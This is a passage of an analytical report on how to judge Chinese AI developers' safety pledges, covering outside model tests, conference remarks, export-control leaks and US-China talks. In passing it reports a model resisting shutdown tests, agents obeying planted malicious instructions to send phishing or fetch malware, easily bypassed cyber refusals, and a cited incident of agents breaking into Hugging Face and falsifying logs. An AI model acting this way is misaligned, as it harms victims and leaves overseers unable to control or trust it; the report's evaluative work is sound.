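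Concordia found that the model often recognised when it was in a shutdown test. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, or it may treat the test as a game and behave worse, so the 40% figure is a poor estimate of how the model would behave in real use.

Concordia's assessment is far better evidence of DeepSeek's conduct than the company's statement that it tests models throughout development, because an outside tester assessed a named model. But if 0813 is a date, as it appears to be, the report came out more than three months after the model. The report doesn't show that DeepSeek waited for any test result before releasing the model.

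### American and British government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, published a report on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and one covering Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that December. *Red Lines* summarises both.

In one test, CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and English, and measured how much of the Chinese Communist Party's position appeared in the answers. CAISI ran the models' weights on its own machines, so filters on a Chinese website could not have affected the results.

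| Model | Party positions in Chinese-language answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, four months later | 25.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 25% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | about 14% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.4% to 3.6% |

The last row is a general baseline, which *Red Lines* doesn't give separately by language. In English, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.9% to 15.9% between the same two versions. The conclusion in *Red Lines* that Chinese models become more aligned with party ideology with each new release is too strong, because the evidence for a trend is two versions of one DeepSeek model. CAISI's figures for the other companies cover only one point in time.

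CAISI also tested how AI agents respond to malicious instructions planted in material they read. DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to obey than American ones, and some sent phishing emails or downloaded malware. The ratio is alarming, but it doesn't show how often the agents obeyed. Rates of 12% and 1% would give the same ratio as 60% and 5%, though an agent that obeyed 60% of the time would be much less safe than one that obeyed 12% of the time.

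In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. For each open-weight model, it found an older closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases. Both open-weight models in the study were Chinese. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro about five, according to ASPI. In 2025, the UK institute had put the lag at six to ten months. On simulated attacks against whole networks, the gap was still about seven months, and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

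A four-month gap can mean a big difference in ability if closed models are improving very quickly. The British researchers also found it easy to get past DeepSeek's refusals on cyber tasks. This result is more troubling for anyone judging a safety promise, because the developer controls its safeguards much more directly than its distance from the frontier.

Alex Colville, who wrote the ASPI newsletter after leaving the China Media Project, thinks American chip controls are partly to blame because they make Chinese companies use scarce computing power to build models rather than test them. He may be right, but the British test can't confirm it, and a company short of chips can also decide to test more and release less.

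### What CNAS adds

*Red Lines* mostly compiles tests run by others. Its chart of scores on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, uses results from Concordia AI, CAISI, an academic study and American developers' own model cards. The testers gave models different software tools and sometimes different subsets of the tasks, and *Red Lines* acknowledges that better tools raise scores on the same tasks. The chart may therefore exaggerate the American lead where it compares an American company's best effort with a Chinese model in Concordia's standard set-up.

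DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on text questions about practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%. On a benchmark of harmful biology questions, several companies' models almost stopped refusing when the companies moved to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao, and from 34% to under 1% for MiniMax's models.

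Refusal rates later recovered, and Daniel Remler, who wrote the report, suspects that developers were raising their scores after public benchmarks exposed the problem. His suspicion is reasonable, but refusal rates would also recover if a company learned of the problem from a public test and fixed the underlying fault. Remler also writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, which conflicts with his own statement that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse harmful biology questions at high rates.

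### Colville's questions to three chatbots

Colville's own test, for the China Media Project in July 2025, was much smaller. He asked Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek R1-0528, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek R1 named none and praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. When he asked GLM-4.5 about Taiwan's democratisation, it denied that it had taken place.

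He used no American model for comparison, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. He also reached DeepSeek through OpenRouter, a third-party service, so the answer is better evidence about the weights than about DeepSeek's own app. The answers are good illustrations, and anyone can repeat the questions in a few minutes. CAISI's 190-question test is much stronger evidence for the same point.

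### How far the testers agree

| Tester | Possible interest in the result | Ease of repeating the test | Main risks chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Works with the companies and organised their pledge | Low, because it hides most names | Faulty code, malware, hallucination |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed; wrote the framework it applies | Moderate | Weapons, cyberattacks, deception, self-replication |
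| Concordia AI | Promotes cooperation; DeepSeek was a client | Fairly high, with standard benchmarks | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| CAISI | Part of a government that competes with China | Fairly high for anyone with its questions | Hijacked agents, party positions |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body concerned with security | Moderate, since test networks are hard to rebuild | Cyberattacks |
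| Colville | Critic of party control over AI | High, but very few questions | Political content |

Much of the apparent disagreement between tests comes from testers choosing different risks. A tester who asks about Tiananmen will find censorship and one who asks for malware will find weak refusals, but these findings are compatible and may come from the same model.

Testers with very different interests agree that safeguards in many Chinese models fail too easily when someone sets out to defeat them. CAICT found this for coding models, the British institute found it for DeepSeek's cyber refusals, and Concordia found it in a report that DeepSeek had paid for. CAICT and a British government body have little reason to support each other's findings, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another think tank quoting either of them. *Red Lines* adds less evidence because it partly relies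 on CAISI's and Concordia's results.

The reports agree less on whether this is a Chinese problem. *Red Lines* calls capable Chinese models "recklessly permissive". In Concordia's first report, open-weight models were about as safe as closed ones except in biology, where they did notably worse. Both findings can be roughly right, because *Red Lines* usually compares Chinese models with the best American ones, while Concordia's closed group also included models with poor safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms also put all three Chinese companies below Anthropic.

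### What a poor result says about a pledge

A poor test result is evidence about the fourth level of a commitment, whether it reduces risk. If a signatory promised to red-team its models and its latest model still writes malware for beginners, the promise has done little to reduce that risk so far. But the result can't show that the company skipped the red-teaming.

Some failures do give a little more evidence about the testing. Tencent's refusal rate on a public benchmark fell from 98% to 6%, a drop so large that even a modest check before release should have caught it. Either Tencent didn't run such a check on the new model, or it saw the result and released the model anyway. Both are bad, but only the first means that the testing was missing. The AIIA pledge never mentions biology, so Tencent could have neglected biology questions completely without breaking the pledge's wording.

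Comparisons between versions are more useful than a single score. Concordia found that DeepSeek's August model was substantially safer than its April one. That is decent evidence that someone at DeepSeek worked on safety in between, though the pledge may have had nothing to do with it. Such comparisons could also count against a company whose models become more capable every few months while their safeguards stay weak.

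Published company safety results would help connect a model's behaviour to its developer's conduct, but there are very few. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found a published safety result for the specific model in only 31 cases, or 3.6%, and no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

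The 3.6% figure does not measure broken promises, because the count includes models released before the pledges and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. The Chinese companies may also have tested their models privately. The nine releases whose results were available at or before launch are more useful to an assessor, because outsiders can check the developers' figures by running the same kind of test on the released models.

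## What interviews, conferences and press leaks add

Outsiders learn how a company's staff spent their time before a model's release, or whether officials are arguing over what it may release next, only if someone talks about it. Tests of the released model can't show either. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Chinese developers put many hours into the tests they submit to regulators, and that nearly all of that time is spent on political content and social issues. The published standard lists the topics, but nobody could work out the hours from it.

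Remarks like this are evidence about the middle two levels of a commitment, internal rules and actual practice, where documents are thinnest.

### What visitors heard in Shanghai

The World AI Conference of July 2026 is a useful case because the Asia Society published two accounts of it side by side. Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, both fellows of the society's Center for China Analysis, attended the conference in Shanghai and formed rather different impressions of Chinese AI safety.

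Graylin learned things that companies rarely publish. Engineers told him that Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that Chinese developers still train their leading models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell hardware through partners abroad. He also heard that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, but that companies planning to expand overseas often resist because state ownership can count against them there.

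Graylin and colleagues don't name the people behind these claims, so "several interlocutors" could be people at five companies or three colleagues at one. Readers can still check some claims. For example, Graylin writes, without giving a source, that the state now owns part of DeepSeek, and company records may confirm that.

Graylin's contacts also wanted things from their American visitor. They most often asked for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Several also argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more chips, since laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. That may be true, but they have a motive to say it because they want chips. The admission that they depend on Blackwell hardware is more believable, because it could prompt Washington to tighten its controls.

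The setting can also affect how speakers describe their work. Alex Colville, writing for ASPI, calls the conference a "shopfront" where China presents its products and governance ideas in terms foreigners can follow. A Chinese researcher on a panel there may talk about "loss of control" because visitors use that phrase, even if colleagues at home would describe the same work as quality testing.

An employee who criticises a regulator in front of foreigners also takes a greater political risk than one who praises it, so silence is weak evidence of agreement. Anonymity makes criticism safer, but it means nobody's reputation suffers if the claim is wrong.

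### Where Graylin and Triolo disagree

Graylin concluded that developers treat safety as compliance and already find the government's rules burdensome. He found little attention to the misuse of AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and wrote that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the labs' priorities.

Triolo, who had also attended in 2025, saw a "major evolution in thinking". In his view, Beijing was building a network of evaluators instead of a single AI safety institute, so foreigners who kept asking where the institute was had asked the wrong question. Shanghai AI Lab develops much of the testing infrastructure, while Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why.

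Much of the difference probably comes from whom each man met. Graylin cites heads of laboratories, engineers and people close to the regulators. Triolo draws on safety panels and closed meetings, which attract evaluators and governance researchers, and he used his panel talk to argue for independent evaluators. People who test models for dangerous behaviour are likely to report growing interest in it. Graylin also notes that some safety institutions are paying more attention to loss of control. Both men can therefore be right if a few institutes take the problem seriously while most of the companies building the leading models don't.

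Graylin and Triolo disagree about the Chinese government's approach to AI safety. Graylin thinks regulators still care mainly about controlling information, and that Beijing is unlikely to take up proposals for cooperation based on the risk of losing control of AI. He expects it to be more interested in stopping criminals from misusing AI. Triolo considers Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and says China has largely settled whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Their different contacts can't fully explain this disagreement, because both men are judging the same government.

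Documents published since then partly support both. In September a CAC official and then TC260 warned about models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, so Triolo was right that officials would take up the subject. But no binding national rule yet requires companies to test for such behavior, which fits Graylin's account.

The companies may have become more attentive to misuse since July. At an event in Hong Kong in November, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do real harm. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. A statement from a named executive whose company has acted on his concern is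 better evidence than an anonymous remark at a conference. However, Yao was talking about people misusing models, so his comment doesn't contradict Graylin on loss of control.

### Shanghai AI Lab can't demand a rival's model

Triolo thinks Shanghai AI Lab may be the most technically capable evaluator in China, partly because it trains large models itself. But he found little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to demand unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model.

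This matters because a thorough evaluation involves more than questioning a chatbot. Triolo lists checkpoints (copies saved during training), activation data (records of what happens inside a model as it works) and details of the model's architecture. The lab can record activations itself once a developer publishes a model's weights, but that is too late to stop the release. For a closed model, the lab needs the developer's help from the start. The developer has a reason to refuse, because the lab makes its own InternLM models and has commercial operations.

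Nothing public shows that the lab could make a developer suspend a model that crossed its red line. Officials may put pressure on companies in private, and the lab's director has some influence over standards through TC260. A regulation that gives the lab access to unreleased models, or a signed agreement with a named developer, would be much better evidence of authority. Until one appears, the safest conclusion is that the lab tests the models it can get.

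### The July leak

Press leaks can be checked against what happened later, and the outcome of one from July 2026 is now mostly known. According to RANE, a geopolitical analysis company, Reuters reported on 7 July that Chinese officials had met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models. RANE's summary includes two harsher ideas: making leaks of Chinese AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, and restricting the funding of AI start-ups.

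Graham Webster, editor-in-chief of DigiChina, went through the Reuters story passage by passage in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* The story relied on three unnamed people. Two said that meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on both closed and more open models. Two said that officials were still debating the scope and that the limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether the limits would ever take effect. The companies involved reportedly included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

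A Financial Times report the same month, which Trivium China discussed on its podcast, also mentioned possible limits on sending training data and model weights abroad, and a possible ban on using foreign factories to make chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance.

Yet laboratory heads told Graylin in Shanghai that the government had not pressed them to close their weights. They said Alibaba had kept some models closed for business reasons. Graylin offered three possible explanations: the laboratories might not have been told of the plan, officials might have been divided over it, or the restrictions might be narrower than a general move to closed weights.

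Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China based a more specific forecast on which ministry was running the meetings. The Commerce Ministry has few legal tools for the job, so she named two lists it could use, one of them the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. She guessed that companies could offer a new model online straight away but would need approval before publishing its weights.

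### What the October announcement requires

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to that catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Concordia AI analysed these controls on 29 October. Six of the AI items would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

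The proposals include a ban on AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also ban models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category of data under Chinese law.

For frontier models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture designs and other core technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

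- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached that level, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models qualified, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, but none from DeepSeek or Z.ai.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft doesn't say whose ranking counts.

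The treatment also depends on how the technology leaves China. The table combines details from The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), ChinaTalk and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

| What the company does with a licensable model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it to foreigners through a website, app or API | No export licence |
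| Publishes new weights openly | Automatic licence |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |
| Runs it on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic licence |
| Leaves online weights that are already public | No export licence |

One duty has applied since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for foreign use or let a foreign owner take control of them. The duty also covers transfers they had begun but not finished by then. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) noted on 20 November that the exact activities companies must register were still unsettled. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described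 the catalogue changes as a proposal on 3 December.

### Which explanation held

Graylin's third explanation, that the restrictions were narrower than a general move to closed weights, fits best. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use abroad. Its operators have an interest in making the registration system look easy, but closing China's open models was clearly not the immediate aim.

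The first explanation, that laboratories didn't know, can't be true of all of them if Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the meetings. It may be true of the people Graylin met, since he doesn't say which laboratories they led. A fourth possibility, which he didn't list, is that they knew about the talks and preferred not to discuss them with a visitor from an American think tank.

The evidence for the second explanation, division among officials, is suggestive at most. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* found that Beijing had not spoken "with one voice" about open models. Xi encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry tied it to compliance systems. An automatic licence could be a compromise between two camps, but united officials could also have designed it to keep models open while recording where they go.

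The leaks were accurate on the main points. The Commerce Ministry led, the proposal covers open and closed models, and models already public are exempt. Akin's summary of the October package doesn't include the new offence or the limits on start-up funding, so officials may have dropped or postponed them. The ministries used one of the two lists Schaefer had named. She also guessed correctly that the draft would treat hosted access and weights differently, although it promises open models a much quicker approval than she feared.

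The laboratory leaders may have told Graylin the literal truth about pressure to close weights, but their answer was a poor guide to what came next. They might have answered differently if asked whether any ministry had discussed export licences with them.

It is also uncertain how narrow the controls will be in practice. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) describes automatic licensing as "immediate approval upon filing". Officials could presumably stop granting these approvals automatically. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether automatic licensing will be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI.

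The Commerce Ministry says the controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the controls are mainly about leverage, since they also cover chip designs and computing clusters that pose no obvious danger of misuse. The ban on attack tools is clearly a safety measure, but the frontier-model rule looks more like protection of valuable technology, because a model could need a licence just for being among the world's ten safest. ChinaTalk's description of the registration form mentions the recipient, the end use and the secrecy grade, but no safety test.

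Companies have already changed some releases. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Moonshot, like Tencent, reduced its new model's offensive cyber abilities. The timing suggests that the companies were responding to the draft, but Alibaba had kept a top model closed before the leak. Z.ai's conduct is easier to interpret because it preceded the draft by at least two months. The company carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August.

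### Working rules for unnamed sources and conference remarks

1. Count the sources behind each claim. Reuters had three in total, but only two supported the statement that officials were considering limits on open models.
2. Keep the original doubts. "Officials discussed limits that may apply only to future models" should not become "China plans to close its models".
3. Record the question as well as the answer, if the interviewer gives it. "No pressure to close weights" does not mean "no new rules".
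4. Note each speaker's job, employer and audience, and what they might want from the listener. Give more weight to a statement that could cost them something.
5. Check whether the speaker or institution has made the same point in Chinese to a domestic audience. If so, it is less likely to be a courtesy to foreign guests.
6. Write down in advance what would confirm the claim. After the Reuters story, Webster suggested watching for closed releases from laboratories that had previously published their best models, and for open models with limits required by the government.
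7. Once an official text appears, cite that instead of the leak. Then go back and mark which parts of the leak were right, including anything that never happened.
8. Don't use an unnamed source alone to claim that a company broke a promise. Say that someone alleges it, and look for a document, a test result or a named witness.

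## Checking one commitment step by step

An assessor can check a commitment in seven steps: quote the clause, split it into claims, assign each claim to one of the four levels, list the evidence to expect, search for it, remove duplicates, and record a dated verdict. DeepSeek's promise to test its models before release is a good example because many people have written about it but there is rather little evidence.

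### The clause and its claims

The promise is the second of the six commitments DeepSeek signed in December 2024. In the China AI Industry Alliance's English text, red-teaming experts are to test models rigorously "prior to their release or update". AGORA, which hosts the text, marks it as an unofficial copy, so the Chinese original is the version to quote, with the English beside it.

The word "rigorously" needs the most careful reading. The Chinese text of the July 2025 version has no equivalent, so a translator probably added it to the 2024 English too. Unless the 2024 Chinese text shows otherwise, the safest assumption is that DeepSeek promised to test its models without saying how rigorously.

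The words "or update" make the promise much more demanding. DeepSeek has released at least two versions of V4 Pro, labelled 0424 and 0813, and the promise covers both. If the company tested the first but not the second, it broke the promise. But the clause doesn't define an update, so a company could argue that a small change to a hosted model doesn't count.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for splitting a promise into claims. It turns the eight broad commitments American companies made to the White House in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. The commitment on red-teaming became three questions: whether a company tested its models itself, whether outsiders tested them too, and whether the tests covered the listed risks. The paper then scores 16 companies, giving a point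 only when a company's own documents showed that it had done what the question described. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

A zero in this method may only reflect a lack of published documents, so it is better to allow "unknown" as a separate answer for a company as quiet as DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's clause gives six claims:

1. DeepSeek signed the pledge.
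2. An internal rule requires a red-team test before every release or update.
3. DeepSeek employs or hires people who know how to red-team a model.
4. They tested V4 Pro 0813 before its release.
5. Their tests covered the pledge's priorities, such as reasoning and performance in healthcare and finance.
6. The testing made the model safer.

Claim 4 names a version because a single test of one model would seem to confirm the looser claim that "DeepSeek tests its models." The list leaves out tests for biological, chemical or cyber dangers because the clause doesn't cover them.

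### What should be visible

Most of the claims fit one level easily, but staffing is harder to place. A red team that exists only on an organisation chart is evidence about internal rules, and it becomes evidence of practice once it has tested something.

It is best to write down the expected evidence before searching, since people easily persuade themselves that they found what they were looking for. A firm rule should leave a written policy, perhaps on CAICT's disclosure site, and a test of V4 Pro 0813 should leave a dated report. A company with its own red team would probably advertise for staff at some point, though one that used contractors would not. If the testing reduced risk, attacks that worked on the April version should fail more often on the August one. Ideally, a record would also show a fault that the red team found and the developers fixed.

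The search then needs to cover both Chinese and English. Useful Chinese searches combine 深度求索 (DeepSeek) with 红队测试 (red-team testing), 安全评估 (safety assessment) or 人工智能安全承诺 (the pledge's title). In English, the exact version number works better than the company's name alone, which brings up thousands of news stories. The most promising places to look are DeepSeek's technical reports and model pages, CAICT's site, the CAC's register and the websites of outside testers.

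A search that finds nothing is worth recording, along with its date and search terms. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents and used a language model to find more, but they still warn that their collection is incomplete. Companies place important pages several layers deep in their websites and take down old ones. "No published test found on this date, in these places" is an honest result that another person can check by repeating the search.

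The register could partly help with claim 4. An entry for DeepSeek's chatbot would show that the company assessed the service before launch. That assessment would mostly cover forbidden content, which the AIIA clause doesn't exclude. But the entry wouldn't show whether the company assessed later updates.

### Removing repeats

Singer, Colville and many journalists mention the signature, but they all depend on the AIIA's list, so their accounts count as one source. DeepSeek's statement to the press that it red-teams its models throughout development also counts as one source, however many newspapers print it.

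Negative assessments can also rely on the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute's F for risk assessment and SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results both rest largely on what companies publish, so they are not independent evidence that DeepSeek fails to test its models.

Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro 0813 is separate evidence because Concordia ran its own tests, although DeepSeek paid for them. CAICT's report on the 18 companies' disclosures is also separate evidence, but it doesn't name DeepSeek.

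### The verdict in December 2026

| Claim | Level | Evidence to expect | Evidence found | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. DeepSeek signed | Announced | Its name on the list | An entry for "Beijing DeepQuest", which otherwise matches DeepSeek's registered name | Almost certain | A Chinese list without 深度求索 |
| 2. A rule requires testing before every release or update | Internal rules | A policy, and a person who can stop a release | No published safety framework | Unknown | An entry on CAICT's site that describes the rule |
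| 3. It has red-teaming specialists | Internal rules | A named team, job advertisements or a contractor | The company's general statement that it red-teams | Plausible, on its own word | A team leader or contractor who describes the work |
| 4. They tested V4 Pro 0813 before release | Carried out | A dated report on this version | An outside assessment, published in November | Not shown | Proof that testing began before the release |
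| 5. The tests covered the pledge's priorities | Carried out | A list of tests | Nothing specific | Unknown | A published list with results |
| 6. Testing made the model safer | Effective | Fewer successful attacks, and a record of a fix | The model is safer than the April version but still gives way to adaptive attacks | Safer, for unknown reasons | A record that links a test to a fix |

Averaging these verdicts into one grade would be a mistake. DeepSeek would get a middling mark, and readers couldn't tell that the signature is nearly certain while the test itself is unproven. A fair summary is that DeepSeek promised to test its models before release, but public evidence does not show whether it did so for V4 Pro 0813.

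The easiest missing fact to obtain is probably the date Concordia first had access to the model, since an assessor can ask for it. If Concordia had access before the release, claim 4 becomes much stronger. In any case, the assessor should return to the table when DeepSeek releases its next flagship model.

### How much silence proves

"Unknown" is often the right verdict, but silence is still weak evidence. A simple calculation, using invented inputs for an imaginary company, shows how weak.

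Suppose there are 200 companies, and half of them test their models for dangerous capabilities. An assessor who picks one at random should start with a 50% estimate that it tests. Suppose also that 60% of the companies that test publish nothing about it, and 95% of the others publish nothing either. That leaves 60 silent companies that test and 95 that don't. About 39% of these 155 companies test, so the assessor should lower the estimate from 50% to 39% if the company has published nothing.

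A signature brings the estimate back up slightly. If 90% of companies that test would sign a pledge and 70% of those that don't test would too, then 54 of the 60 silent testers sign, as do 66.5 of the 95 others. The estimate rises to 54 out of 120.5, or about 45%. The increase is small because signing is so easy that most companies that don't test would sign anyway.

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The starting odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.60/0.95 for the silence and by 0.90/0.70 for the signature gives odds of 0.81 to 1, or a probability of 45%.

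Publication would be much stronger evidence than either. On these figures, 40 of the 100 companies that test publish something, and only five of the companies that don't test do, so there is an 89% chance that a company that publishes also tests.

The estimate depends heavily on how often companies that test keep quiet about it:

| Share of testing companies that stay silent | Estimate after silence | After silence and a signature |
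|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 30% | 24% | 29% |
| 60% | 39% | 45% |
| 80% | 46% | 52% |
| 95% | 50% | 56% |

A company's silence about testing is strong evidence that it did none when nearly every company that tests publishes its results, but almost no evidence when hardly any do. If Chinese companies that test usually keep the results to themselves, an assessor who expects them to disclose as much as American companies do will read too much into their silence.

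It is hard to find out whether companies test their models. SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6% is the share of models with published test results, so companies could have tested anywhere from 3.6% of their models to nearly all of them.

Disclosure norms also differ by subject. The 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them got zero. They had a good reason to say little, since detailed descriptions of security measures help attackers. DeepSeek's silence about the security of its unreleased models is therefore even weaker evidence than its silence about red-teaming.

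The calculation also treats silence and the signature as independent, which they may not be. The AIIA pledge includes a promise to disclose safety measures, so a signatory that tests has an extra reason to publish. If only 45% of signatories that test stayed silent, the final estimate would fall from 45% to 38%. But signatories may think that a report to CAICT is disclosure enough. If 80% of signatories that test published nothing else, the estimate would rise to 52%. The same two facts can raise or lower the starting figure, depending on how often signatories that test stay silent, which nobody has measured.

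None of these percentages applies directly to DeepSeek, because it has not been silent. It told the press that it tests its models, and it paid Concordia to look for dangerous capabilities in one of them. The calculation fits DeepSeek better on the narrower question of whether it tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

### Claims that need private access

For four kinds of claim, a better search won't help much, because the evidence stays inside the company.

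| Claim | Why outsiders can't settle it | Access that could |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests models it hasn't released | Both the model and the results are private | Outside testers working with the company before launch |
| Thieves can't easily steal the weights | Publishing the details would weaken the protection | Inspection, including staged break-ins |
| Staff use powerful models safely inside the company | Nobody outside sees the models at work | Incident reporting, backed by inspection of logs |
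| Managers delayed a release for safety reasons | A company can give a safety reason for a commercial delay, or the reverse | Confidential review of release records |

Internal use may be the most urgent of these. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents became public partly because they had outside victims. Outsiders probably wouldn't learn that an agent had misbehaved on a Chinese laboratory's own computers unless the laboratory had to report it.

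To check whether a safety finding delayed a release, a reviewer needs to see what managers knew and when. The company could let a regulator read the test results, the launch schedule and the meeting minutes, and the regulator could publish one sentence confirming that it did.

Companies could also make later review more reliable, without revealing anything now, by publishing a cryptographic hash of their test report on the day of a release. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. A reviewer who sees the report a year later can compute the hash again and confirm that nobody has rewritten it. This would settle the date in claim 4, but it wouldn't show that the tests were any good or even that they took place.

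Mutual recognition of test results is meant to let one country rely on tests done in another. American officials would accept a Chinese laboratory's results for a Chinese model, and Chinese officials would accept an American laboratory's results for an American model. Neither side would have to hand over an unreleased model, but both would need the same definition of a dangerous result, similar methods and some confidence in the other's testers.

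Open-weight models would be a sensible place to start. Shanghai AI Lab and the American CAISI could agree on a set of tests, each run them on the published weights of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, and compare scores. Neither would have to share secrets, and they would find any large disagreement before either government relied on the other's results for a closed model.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a modest improvement that needs no access. A pledge could state what evidence would show it had been kept, and require each signatory to publish a report six months later on what it did for each promise. The 18 companies that reported to CAICT did so after seven months, fairly close to this timetable.

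### The US and China dialogue

Some of this access may eventually depend on talks between the Chinese and US governments, which began in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Both are economic negotiators, so any detailed discussion of model tests would need other participants.

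Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the date of the next round as November, while the White House said "by November", as Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted. The American text also uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so someone who read only that version might think the talks concerned a hypothetical future system. The Chinese version uses "AI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

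*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a social media post by 玉渊谭天, gives a Chinese account of the plans for November, citing people connected with the Chinese negotiators. According to the post, the two sides would first discuss a common way of classifying and grading risks, including which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would also work out which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a country fails to report one. The two governments would need common grades before they could recognise each other's tests, because a laboratory's "high risk" rating is of little use to a government that defines high risk differently. Agreeing on grades would still leave them a long way from accepting each other's results.

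On the American side, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri argued on 24 November that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. If the governments agreed on a minimum test, an assessor would have a much clearer standard for checking DeepSeek's pledge, which also covers testing before release.

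Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. China's Foreign Ministry was more cautious, saying that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, pointed out that the ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the four levels, this commitment is an announcement, and only the US side has announced the military part.

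United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. In early December, no account of that meeting was readily available, so it is unclear whether it took place or what it achieved. Trump and Xi were then days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The incident channel remained an agreement in principle, with no public definition of an incident.

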